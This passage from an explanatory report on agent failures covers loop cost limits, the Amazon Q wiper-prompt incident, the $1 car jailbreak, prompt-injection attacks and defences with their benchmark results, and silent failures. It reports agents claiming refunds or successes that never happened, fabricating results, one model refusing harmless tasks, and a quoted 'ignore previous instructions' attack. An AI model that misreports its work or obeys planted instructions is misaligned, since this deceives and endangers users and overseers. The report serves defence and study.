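At $15 per million output tokens, 1,000 replies of 500 tokens cost only $7.50. Nearly all the money goes on processing earlier messages again. By step 20, each message has gone through the model 10.5 times on average. Splunk writes that a customer has by then paid for the same history 20 times, but this is true only of the first message.

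The formula also applies to two agents taking turns, as long as every message enters both contexts. It stops applying when the conversation no longer fits into the model's context. If the limit is 200,000 tokens, this conversation reaches it at turn 400. If the scaffold then drops the oldest messages, each later turn costs 60 cents, and the total grows linearly. Some providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which lowers the bill.

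With that limit, spending $47,000 would take about 78,000 turns. Over eleven days, that is one turn every 12 seconds, a realistic pace for two agents exchanging short messages. The reported total is therefore possible, even though the weekly figures do not support it.

### Rules that stop a loop

The simplest protection is a turn limit, which caps the number of calls to the model. Anhaia's sample code allows 10, and Okodi suggests that even a generous limit of 50 would have prevented the runaway. With the figures above, the input for 50 turns costs at most $1.91. A difficult task that is going well may need more turns, so developers have to base the limit on the length of successful runs.

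The count of replies has to cover the whole task. If each agent has its own counter, and the counter restarts whenever a message arrives, two agents can answer each other forever without either reaching the limit. The max_tokens setting doesn't prevent this because it limits the length of each reply, not the number of replies.

A turn limit does not control the size of each turn. GetOnStack described a second problem in which agents, without looping, loaded whole sets of documentation for every request. They used 45,000 tokens instead of the expected 1,000, and cost $1,350 a day instead of $30. A hard budget in dollars catches both problems, because the scaffold blocks further calls once the task has spent it.

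Anhaia's code adds each call's cost to the total only after the call, so the last call can exceed the budget, and several agents working at once can exceed it by more. A stricter scaffold calculates the most the next call could cost and refuses the call if too little money remains. The developer's post that PulseAugur summarises also calls for a limit on the whole run, enforced before each call. The agents should not do this accounting themselves. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a finding that frontier models cannot predict when their token budget will run out.

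Repeated-state detection can end a loop sooner. Before each tool call, the scaffold converts the tool's name and inputs into a short code, called a hash, which is the same for identical calls. It then compares the hash with those of earlier calls. Anhaia's detector stops the run at the second match, or at the third for tools an agent may reasonably call again, such as a status check.

Exact matching fails to detect a loop if the wording changes. Saurabh_Kumar_, in *Agentic QA*, describes an agent that spent about $50 overnight on variations of "I am checking...". The developer says a basic iteration limit missed them because the wording changed, but a true turn limit would have stopped the agent regardless of wording. Anhaia's claim that a hash would have caught the $47,000 loop on its second round is also doubtful, because Anhaia describes the requests as only "effectively" the same, so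 their wording may have differed.

A better detector would track progress on the task instead of the agents' wording. In the market-research team, the scaffold could record whether the last ten turns had added a source, changed a figure or completed a section of the report. If not, the agents would be repeating themselves, however they phrased it. This detector takes more effort to build, and a developer has to decide what counts as progress for each kind of task.

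The team also needs an explicit test for when the work is done. "Stop when the analysis is good" can lead to the loop that Okodi imagines, in which a verifier finds something new to question in every revision. A better rule might require five named sections, a source for every figure and no unresolved objection from the first review. Code can check the first two requirements. After the first review, the verifier may raise new points only about text that has changed.

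The completion test must also allow for failure. AG2's agents could not finish the ribbon problem because it lacked information that more discussion could not supply. "Cannot complete: the amount of ribbon is missing" should be an acceptable ending. ChatDev's repaired version combined a completion test with a limit on rounds, so work ended even if it never satisfied the reviewer.

Developers sometimes rely on alerts instead of these limits, but the agents continue until someone reads the alert and acts. Suppose the loop in the example triggers an alert when its cost reaches $10, after about 23 minutes at one turn every 12 seconds. If the engineer on duty is asleep and sees the alert eight hours later, the cost will have reached about $1,400. A cutoff at $10 would stop the loop without waiting for the engineer, so the delay would add no cost.

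ZenML describes a warning at 80% of the daily budget, followed by automatic suspension as spending approaches the limit. The warning gives a person the chance to approve more money for a task that is going well. If nobody responds, the scaffold should save the work so far and report the task as unfinished, so staff can resume it without paying for the same steps again.

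## The Amazon Q extension: instructions planted by outsiders

Most of the failures so far were accidental, but in July 2025 an outsider planted instructions in an official release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The release was version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The instructions, written in plain English, were for the agent to delete its user's files and cloud resources. They had no effect because the code around them contained an error.

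### How the text got into the release

The extension's source code is on GitHub, a public site where outsiders can propose changes. CodeBuild, an AWS service, automatically built and ran proposed code on a machine whose memory held an access token, which works like a password for software. In a bulletin about CodeBuild, AWS (2025) explained that the attacker used this process to extract the token. Anyone with the token could change the extension's code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped". The theft would have done far less damage under least privilege, which means giving a token only the permissions it needs.

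*Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, by Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, reconstructs the next steps from public records. On July 13 the attacker stored the instructions in a separate file and changed the packaging script to fetch that file only for public releases, so test builds did not contain it. Amazon released version 1.84.0 on July 17.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the CodeBuild weakness to AWS. While investigating, AWS found that someone had already used it. AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the planted code and released version 1.85.0, about 31 hours after 1.84.0 by Zenity's timeline. It also withdrew 1.84.0 and told customers to stop using existing copies.

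AWS did not warn the public until the evening of July 23, hours after 404 Media published *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticises this delay because an earlier warning would have let customers check their computers sooner. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that the planted instructions were deliberately defective. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports 964,000 installations, but this counts every installation since the extension first appeared, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

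### Did it harm anyone?

AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that no customer's systems changed. The security company Wiz, in *CodeBreach*, says the code ran on users' machines. The two accounts are compatible because, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the planted code started when a user launched the extension, but the error prevented it from calling the agent.

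Every copy of the release contained the same error, which stopped the code from working, so AWS could tell by examining the code that nobody had lost data. Corey Quinn, the AWS commentator, objected that Amazon could not know this because the agent would have recorded its deletions only on the user's own computer. His objection would be strong if the code had worked on some machines.

In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Bargury asks three questions that are harder to settle: how long the weakness existed, what else the token gave access to, and where the proposed change that captured the token can be found. AWS's first repair was also incomplete. In August 2025, Wiz found that the new memory protection had missed one process, and used that gap and a faulty access filter to take over a different AWS repository. AWS corrected the filter within two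 days and strengthened the memory protection in September. After auditing its logs, AWS (2026) concluded that no one else had used the flaw Wiz demonstrated.

The main fault was the stolen token, which the attacker could also have used to distribute ordinary malware. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard made a similar point when he told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." But the agent did make the attack easier to write. The attacker could write a short prompt instead of a deletion program, because the agent already had access to the user's files and the planted code started it with approval requests turned off.

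Prompt injection more often comes through a file the assistant reads, so the attacker doesn't need access to the product's code. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged that these assistants could run commands without confirmation if a user had them read a malicious file.

### The $1 car

In an older case, a user gave the harmful instructions. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, one of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by saying it was a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Gizmodo reproduces Bakke's December 17 post about the exchange.

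Landymore explains in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that the offer was not binding. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada after reasonably relying on a chatbot's answer, but a customer who had dictated the answer would find it hard to argue that they had relied on it. Fullpath, which supplied the dealer's chatbot, shut it down on that website. Fullpath's chief executive said that most attempts to trick the chatbot had failed, even though some people kept trying for hours.

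Bakke's instructions could harm only the dealership, but an outsider's can harm a user who has done nothing wrong and never sees them. The two cases also need different defences, because separating a user's request from fetched documents does not help when the attack is in the request itself, as Bakke's was. It would not have helped with Amazon Q either, because the planted code passed its text to the agent as if the user had typed it.

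*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for a car dealer's chatbot. The model first turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers. The scaffold then removes the message from the context, along with any instruction to agree with everything, before the model writes its reply. The drawback is that the reply cannot use anything from the message that the query left out.

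### Why the weakness persists

A database can keep instructions and data apart. A programmer writes a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer named ___", and sends the name separately. If someone enters a command to delete all records instead of their name, the database looks for a customer whose name is that text. This technique, called a parameterised query, prevents SQL injection, an old attack in which visitors to a website enter commands that its database then runs.

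A language model receives instructions and fetched text as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. OWASP, a software-security organisation, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models.

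David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The developer can put each CV between markers and tell the model to obey nothing inside them, but the markers and the instruction, like Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, are only more text in the context.

### Limiting the agent after it reads untrusted text

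Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend restricting what the agent can do instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. David C relays a simple version of this rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. A stranger cannot send email from a user's account, so an agent reading a stranger's message should not be able to either.

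The strictest design never returns a tool's results to the model. For example, a customer-service agent might choose from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, and ordinary software would then show the result to the customer. Planted text in the result cannot affect the model, but the agent also cannot answer questions about its contents.

A more flexible agent chooses all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email the day's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. Instructions planted in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but they can still change the text of the email.

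The scaffold can give each of many documents to a separate model that has no tools that could do harm and can return only a restricted answer. If the task is to find this month's invoices, for example, each model can answer only yes or no. A malicious file could still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent open other files. All these designs make agents less useful by limiting their freedom to choose the next step.

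### Keeping private data away from outward messages

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent, or a team of agents, that can read private data, reads text from outsiders and can send messages out. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built an example in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. A user asked a team of agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database also contained a planted instruction to send their details to an outside email address. The messaging agent could use both Slack and email, and it sent the summary to Julie and to the outside address. If its email tool could have sent messages only to company staff, the planted instruction could not have got the data out this way.

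A scaffold can enforce this separation by marking the applicants' records and any summaries of them as private, then blocking any email that contains marked text unless the recipient has permission to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe such a rule but tested their agents without one, so their results do not show how much useful work it would block. Under such a rule, a support agent could still write to a customer about that customer's own account, but it might need new permission to pass the details to a delivery company.

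This separation only prevents leaks. The text planted in Amazon Q asked for deletions, which do not require sending anything to anyone.

### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides an agent's work between two models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program. The other, the reader, processes untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results in variables whose contents are never shown to the planner. For the job applicants, the program would fetch the records, have the reader summarise them and send the summary to Julie. Planted text could distort the summary, but it could not add a line to the program that sends another email.

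Even so, the attack on the applicants' data succeeded when every agent in the team used CaMeL. The lead agent's program had inserted the summary into its message to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, puts instructions and data in separate fields, as a parameterised query does, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

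They tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Attackers who design their text to defeat a particular system might succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks did.

The added security made the agents considerably less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's results before seeing any, so the researchers also had to add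 a description of each tool's output format.

Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the attack benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect it recognised a test built around attacks. It completed 69.1% of the same tasks without CaMeL, so most of the refusals probably happened in other set-ups.

### Pinned and signed tool definitions

The model also reads each tool's description. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. A service's operator can change a tool's description after a user has approved it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* recommends treating these descriptions as code.

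With pinning, the scaffold stores a fingerprint of the approved definition and refuses a changed one until someone reviews it. A digital signature proves who published the definition. Neither measure proves that the text is harmless. Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension through its normal process, so a signature on it would presumably have been genuine.

Pinning would have protected anyone who stayed on the previous version for those 31 hours, but it would also have kept the planted code on the computers of anyone who pinned 1.84.0. Its drawbacks are therefore mostly extra review and slower security updates, not failed tasks. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks either measure prevents.

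### Training models to resist

Developers can also train a model to follow its user and ignore instructions in fetched text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

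Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the agent's earlier conversation, which real attackers usually cannot, so a single real attempt would probably succeed less often.

But a real attacker can try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results from a different test of Opus 4.5, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model evidently resists repeated attacks much better in some situations than in others.

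### Ten defences on open-ended tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on 60 tasks that an agent cannot plan completely in advance. Each task includes a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. The table shows some of the results. All rows use GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3.

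| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | A second model filters out suspicious text | 0% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Fixes the set of available tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
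| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks any departure from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Separates the planner from the reader | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 55.0% | 9.0% |

ProtectAI's filter could not tell helpful instructions from attacks. CaMeL failed every task because its planner writes the program before anyone knows what the website will require, such as a login. Its perfect security score means little here because an agent that cannot complete tasks is also of little use to an attacker.

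CaMeL does much better in other tests partly because their tasks are more predictable. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted, require the agent to change its plan. Real work is probably somewhere between the two kinds of test. CaMeL could suit an agent that pays a known supplier every month, but not one that has to navigate unfamiliar websites.

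Meta SecAlign had the best balance in this comparison, and Li and colleagues consider trained resistance the more practical approach. However, they used a generic attack that they say is weak against the newest models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Meta SecAlign and 11 other published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Developers therefore need to combine a resistant model with limits on what the agent can do when that resistance fails, at least for open-ended work.

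### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft published the first version of its taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025, three months before the Amazon Q incident. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, based the taxonomy on tests of the company's agents, advice from other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside developers.

The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, such as an agent serving some users worse than others. It also distinguishes failures found only in agents from older problems, such as hallucination, that matter more when a model can act. Its case study is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent later retrieves it and sends out private data. One recommended fix is to require outside approval for every memory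 change.

Microsoft describes this first version as largely forward-looking. Version 2, published in June 2026, adds what the team learned from a year of testing deployed agents. It has seven new failure modes:

| Addition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or other outside component brings in harmful instructions |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent to another goal |
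| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent accepts the claim |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Screen content that looks harmless to people contains instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases the agent's later decisions |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A malicious tool provider uses descriptions or replies to change how the agent behaves |
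| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details of its tools, prompts or approval rules that help an attacker |

Some of these categories overlap, so two people might classify the same incident differently. For example, a harmful tool description could count as a supply chain compromise or as MCP abuse. The Amazon Q incident fits best under supply chain compromise, although the attacker changed ordinary code as well as adding instructions.

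Besides pinned and signed tools, the new fixes include a full inventory of the outside components each agent uses. Agents should prove their identity cryptographically, and the orchestrator should not grant permissions based on a role an agent merely claims. The scaffold should record where each part of the context came from and limit how much outside text can enter a session. For approvals, Microsoft recommends splitting combined actions into separate requests, basing their descriptions on the actual tool calls, and applying stricter rules to actions that are hard to reverse.

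Microsoft's testers got past human approval steps more consistently than any other safeguard. The company describes how often this and other failures occurred in words such as "high" and "very high", and its announcement does not give the number of systems or attempts. Because the testers were trying to break the agents, their results are better evidence of what a skilled attacker can do than of how often ordinary users come to harm.

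## Errors reported as successes in a long-running agent

An agent can mislead its user for weeks even when no one is attacking it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in one personal assistant between April 9 and June 2, 2026. A failure is silent when the automated checks still report that the system is healthy. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, and Gemini CLI reported a successful move after destroying files, but both users soon found out. Wu's assistant ran unattended, and one of its failures lasted 60 days.

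Wu, an independent researcher, built the assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, and talks to it through WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant runs on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, search about 1,100 notes and send Wu summaries, using models from eight providers. Wu had protected the assistant with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

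### How an encoding fault became industry news

One night the assistant sent Wu an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. Wu traced it back through five steps:

1. A nightly job was using a model to pick out noteworthy items, or "signals", from about 290 notes. Text copied from a web page contained a malformed character.
2. The character interrupted the code that was writing a request to the model. The request went out incomplete, and the receiving service rejected it with an error message about bad JSON, a common data format.
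3. The job printed this message to standard output, the channel for a program's results, instead of standard error, the channel for diagnostics. The surrounding script therefore saved the error message as a signal.
4. A second model call received the saved signals, with instructions to find connections between them. The model wrote a confident account of trouble at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
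5. The assistant sent the account to Wu as a routine summary.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The error became the basis of a fluent summary, whereas a crash would have produced no summary. The most important repair was to redirect the job's diagnostics to standard error, which keeps any error message out of the signals. Removing the malformed character would have fixed only that night's summary.

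Text other than error messages can also cause this. The assistant once stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. Another job received a list of research papers related to Wu's project and announced a software release that had never happened. In both cases, the model's context didn't indicate what the text was or where it came from.

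Wu now strips alerts from the chat history, labels the source of added text and lists forbidden claims in the prompts. In one affected job, the targeted kinds of fabrication fell by 53% to 92%. Wu had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

*The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again* (DeLong) diagnoses the same failure in an unrelated OpenClaw installation, where a scheduled job reported a newly finished brief although the file had not changed for weeks. A script already printed the correct message, such as "No new briefs to send," but a model had been rewriting it. The proposed fix was to send the script's message directly so that the model could not invent anything.

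### Five classes of silent failure

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice, not by which part of the software failed.

| Class | What goes wrong | Incidents | Example, and how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Correct code meets unexpected behaviour in the computer it runs on | 1, plus six smaller events | A standard Mac text tool stopped at an invalid character and killed the monitoring script: 7 days |
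| Design assumption | The code relies on a file location or format that differs in real use | 4 | A component could not find a file and stopped filtering its data: 5 days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | A layer of software discards an error or removes its cause | 5 | "Bad Gateway" messages hid the fact that a free quota had run out: 2 days |
| Fabrication | The system turns an error or unlabelled text into a plausible false report | 4 | A failed weekly review presented leftover headings as its content: weeks |
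| Omission or blocked diagnosis | Someone skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the problem | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed: 60 days |

Only fabrication is new with systems that generate language, though ordinary code can also fabricate. When the weekly review's model call failed, a simple text filter supplied the headings, but the job recorded that a model had written them.

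The backup failure lasted 60 days partly because the Mac was blocking Wu's diagnostic tools as well as the backup job. The job was denied access to the drive, and the tools' empty results went into the records as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including the drive's format and its ownership settings, before the operating system's own log revealed the refusals. Wu's tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

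In another incident, the agent went silent for 13 hours although its model was answering every message. After handling an alert, the agent had written "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename reserved by the software around the model. Whenever that file had content, the software prompted the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. It then deleted the acknowledgement before sending the reply, so Wu received nothing. The software now prevents the agent from writing to reserved files.

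### Who noticed, and how far the findings apply

People found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow or missing summary. The automated tests caught almost none because Wu chose incidents that were silent, and a failure that a test had caught would not have been silent.

Wu also reviewed whether the existing checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The checks would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the same problem in 13 of the 15 cases. Such checks are therefore much better at stopping repeated failures than at catching new ones, although the operators were judging their own repairs.

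A check can fail silently too. For months, 67 of Wu's checks ran no code and passed every time. Wu found them after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass. Wu now tests every new check this way.

The incidents come from one system, on one computer, with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and Claude classified the failures without independent labellers, and Claude had also helped to build the assistant and write the incident reports and the paper. The study omits failures that nobody had found yet, so those that went unnoticed longest may be missing. Its stated range for how long failures went unnoticed is 13 hours to 60 days, but it also describes a nine-hour outage in which every alarm failed.

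The frequencies are therefore weak evidence about other agents. The causal accounts are more useful, because each one shows how ordinary components can combine to mislead a user, and anyone can inspect the public code and incident reports. Claude's role in writing them is still a reason for caution. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, tried using Claude and other models to analyse agents' traces but gave up because their plausible findings were not always supported when checked more closely.

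### Four patterns in 900 traces

Roig analysed 900 traces by hand, from three models that each ran ten office-style tasks 30 times. The tasks involved files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig's four patterns are mostly errors by the model itself, whereas most of Wu's incidents began in the software around it.

Models guessed the names of database tables and the values in them without checking them first. One searched for the region "SW" without looking up which codes the database used, got no results and reported zero. This is a silent failure, because the query ran without an error.

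When a company was not in the database, the correct answer was zero, but DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes used figures for a company with a similar name. Roig suspects that training models to be helpful encourages this.

**Distraction by irrelevant text.** One database contained tables that the task did not need. DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 runs because it multiplied order values by prices from one of those tables. The order values were already revenue, so it only had to add them up.

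Models broke down under load, producing endless repetitive text or malformed tool calls, often after repeated errors or when they copied large amounts of data into their code. Granite 4 Small once left out a closing bracket and failed to correct the call in 19 attempts. In another run, Maverick could not get its code to work, so it saved an invented result of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5.

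Roig concludes that size alone does not predict reliability. Among the three main models, the benchmark score rose with size: 58.5% for Granite (32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training), 74.6% for Maverick (400 billion) and 92.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion). The best evidence for the conclusion is a fourth model, DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture as V3.1 but scored only 59.4%, about the same as Granite. Roig attributes V3.1's higher score to its additional training, but its developer has not published enough detail to confirm this.

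Specific instructions helped considerably. Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on one database task, and in all 30 with an instruction to inspect the database's structure first. On a harder task, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 52.9% to 87.5% when the prompt also included an instruction to answer zero for a missing company. That instruction reveals part of the solution, so it works only for problems the developer has foreseen. Roig works for the company behind the benchmark. All three models ran without extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models may do better.

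### Damaged content behind a success code

Faults can also arise between the agent and the model. Many developers use a gateway, software that forwards requests to several model providers. The gateway returns the success code HTTP 200 if a request goes through, but the content may not be intact. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) lists five gateway failures, two of them silent.

In one of the silent failures, conversations lost messages or received parts of other conversations. The software kept all the histories in a shared store. Two requests could read the same history, each add a message and save their own version, so the later save erased the earlier message. Nearly all conversations kept the right context when five ran at once, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at once. Every request still returned a success code. Giving each conversation its own copy of its history fixed the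 problem.

The other silent failure merged separate tool calls. A model may make two calls in one reply, for example to read two files, and the reply arrives in small pieces numbered by call. A bug in the LiteLLM gateway numbered every piece zero, so the receiving program joined the two calls into one invalid call. The error appeared only on the next turn and looked like a network problem. To prevent this, the gateway has to keep count of the calls across the whole reply.

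Five entries are too few to tell how common such faults are. Pandey and Singh found the mixed histories in their own test software, with a simulated provider. They say in their summary that they also discovered the merged tool calls, but in the body of the paper they credit a public bug report.

A similar fault did reach paying customers. Anthropic attributed two months of complaints about the quality of Claude Code to three faults in the scaffold, not to the models (Willison, 2026). One fault came from a change on March 26 that should have cleared Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. It also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.

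### Errors that stop the run

The most direct fix for a case like the invented crisis is a typed error. The tool returns a status, such as "timed out" or "permission denied", separately from the data. The scaffold then retries, uses another source or stops. In Wu's nightly job, the scaffold would have stopped before the second model call.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how a tool's reported status affects a model's honesty when the tool fails. They gave 688 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash that it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool fail every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated an unsupported value or made up an excuse for not giving one. When the tool's status was "error", the model gave no dishonest answers in any of the 172 cases. When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]",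 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

Wu's model made up a story even though its context contained an error message, but the message appeared where the data should have been. A clear label therefore seems to matter more than the words "HTTP Error".

Sethi and colleagues also required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer. Across all types of failure, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails.

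Typed errors cannot help if the tool does not detect its own failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four models. Agents gave false answers in 15.3% of runs when they lacked permission to read a file, but in 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. One agent received half the rows and reported revenue of $32,000, although the true total was $48,750.

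The researchers added a monitor that compared answers with the tools' results and asked the agent to correct mismatches. It reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the tools returned partial data. If a tool returns only half the rows, a total calculated from them matches the tool's result, so the monitor finds no mismatch.

Extra queries can expose some of these faults. Suppose a catalogue lists 120 human samples, 30 of them frozen. The scaffold queries the number of frozen samples and the number of unfrozen ones, then checks that the two add up to 120. If the service ignores the "frozen" condition, it returns 120 both times, so the sum is 240 and the check fails. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built such a check after finding that 11 of 15 public research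 services silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request.

| What happened after the check found a fault | Wrong answers, seven open models |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The scaffold warned the model | 70.1% |
| The scaffold warned the model, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The scaffold withheld the result | 1.7% |

Withholding results also reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% on three GPT-5.6 models, so the problem is not confined to weak models. This is good evidence for letting the scaffold stop the run instead of leaving the decision to the model. However, the agent then usually gave no answer. With the open models, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, though accuracy was unchanged when the service worked. On new kinds of fault, some of which the check could not detect, the scaffold alone still let through 24.5% wrong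 answers, compared with 61.1% without the check.

### Checking the real result

Agents also report actions that never took place. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming success. One agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of it.

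The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

Asking another model to read the trace is a poor substitute for checking the outcome directly. Advani scored model judges on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none exceeded 0.65 on these tasks, even when given the full task requirements. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple statistical classifier reached 0.83, but the surest way to confirm a refund is to look for it in the payment system.

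That system is the system of record, which holds the authoritative data. Reading the result back from it is especially important after a timeout, because the refund may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived. If the agent tries again without checking, the customer may get two refunds.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds a check between the agent and its tools. After an unclear response, the check looks up whether the action took effect. If so, it reports success, and if not, it tries again. If the answer is still uncertain, perhaps because the database updates slowly, it waits and looks again. Each request also carries a unique key, so a service that supports such keys can ignore duplicates. In 300 simulated runs with one small Gemini model, this design significantly reduced duplicate actions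 compared with ordinary retries, with similar task success. The paper does not test the design on live services.

A test run outside the model can check that the whole task is complete in the same way. One task in that experiment was to activate a customer's account, so the test should confirm that the account is active and that the customer received exactly one welcome message. A test that checked only whether the account exists would pass even if the task were half finished.

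The test also has to cover every requirement that matters. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks. In these failures, the code passed its functional tests but did not meet security requirements.

### Alerts on missing output

A job that never starts cannot trigger an error alert. Wu wrote, tested and registered a new daily analysis, but nobody added it to the Mac's schedule. It never ran, so it produced no error and no log to search.

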